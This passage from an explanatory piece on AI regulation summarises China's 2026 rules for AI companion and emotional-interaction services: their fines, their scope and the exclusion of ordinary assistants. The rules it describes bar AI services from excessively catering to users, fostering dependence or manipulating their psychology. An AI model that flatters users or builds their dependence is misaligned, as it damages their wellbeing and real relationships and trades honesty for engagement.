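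China has come closer to restricting sycophancy itself, and its rules cover adults. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. Since 15 July 2026, companies may not cater excessively to users in a way that makes them dependent and damages their real relationships. This assumes that people can get hooked on being catered to, which is a demand-side explanation. The rules also forbid designing services to induce addiction or control users' psychology, which assumes that some companies would do so on purpose.

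The largest fine under the Chinese rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), too little to deter a big company, though regulators can also order a serious offender to stop the service. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that offer no continuing emotional interaction. They therefore don't cover an adult who asks an ordinary assistant about fasting, and the American companion laws mostly don't either.
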